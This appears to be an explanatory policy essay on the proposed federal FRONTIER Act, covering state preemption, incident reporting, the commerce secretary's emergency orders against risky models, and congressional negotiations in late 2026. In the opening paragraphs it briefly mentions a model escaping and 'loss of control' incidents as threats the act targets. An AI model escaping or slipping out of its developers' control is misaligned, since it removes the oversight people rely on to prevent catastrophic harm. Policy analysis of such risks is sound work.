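The FRONTIER Act divides power roughly according to where the harm falls. Washington would handle threats that can hurt people anywhere, such as a pathogen or an escaped model, and Florida could still protect its children from chatbots. Both conservative principles support this division. It also answers the strongest objection to earlier proposals, because states would lose only the powers the federal government was starting to use.

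In some ways the act would cover more than California's law. Its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring that anyone get hurt, so it would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It also defines a large developer partly by spending, so a company that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million would have to meet the act's duties for large developers, though it would be exempt from California's heaviest ones.

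Free-market writers will find the emergency orders harder to accept. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Developers could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

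These limits are close to what Juan Londoño asked for after the ban on Fable. The act would also make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could use export controls again by citing another reason, such as espionage.

Preemption also makes everyone depend on the Commerce Department. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. If his department wrote weak rules, states could not pass stronger ones. A federal minimum that states could exceed would solve this problem, but companies would again face different rules in different states. Congress could instead delay preemption until the federal rules take effect and end it if the department stops enforcing them. Free-market writers could support that if their real objection is to conflicting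 laws, because companies would never face two sets of rules at once.

### From September to December

In September the most active negotiations were in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of these talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let companies police themselves. The disagreement over preemption was therefore also about what states would get in return.

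By early December Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 and was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, though the new Congress might produce a federal standard.

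The election gives conservatives a reason to reconsider a national rule. Many favored one when they expected Republicans to write it. A Democratic Congress would probably demand stricter duties in exchange for preemption, and Trump could veto the bill. If the two sides can't agree, California's rules will in practice keep applying to the largest developers, including those with customers in Montana.
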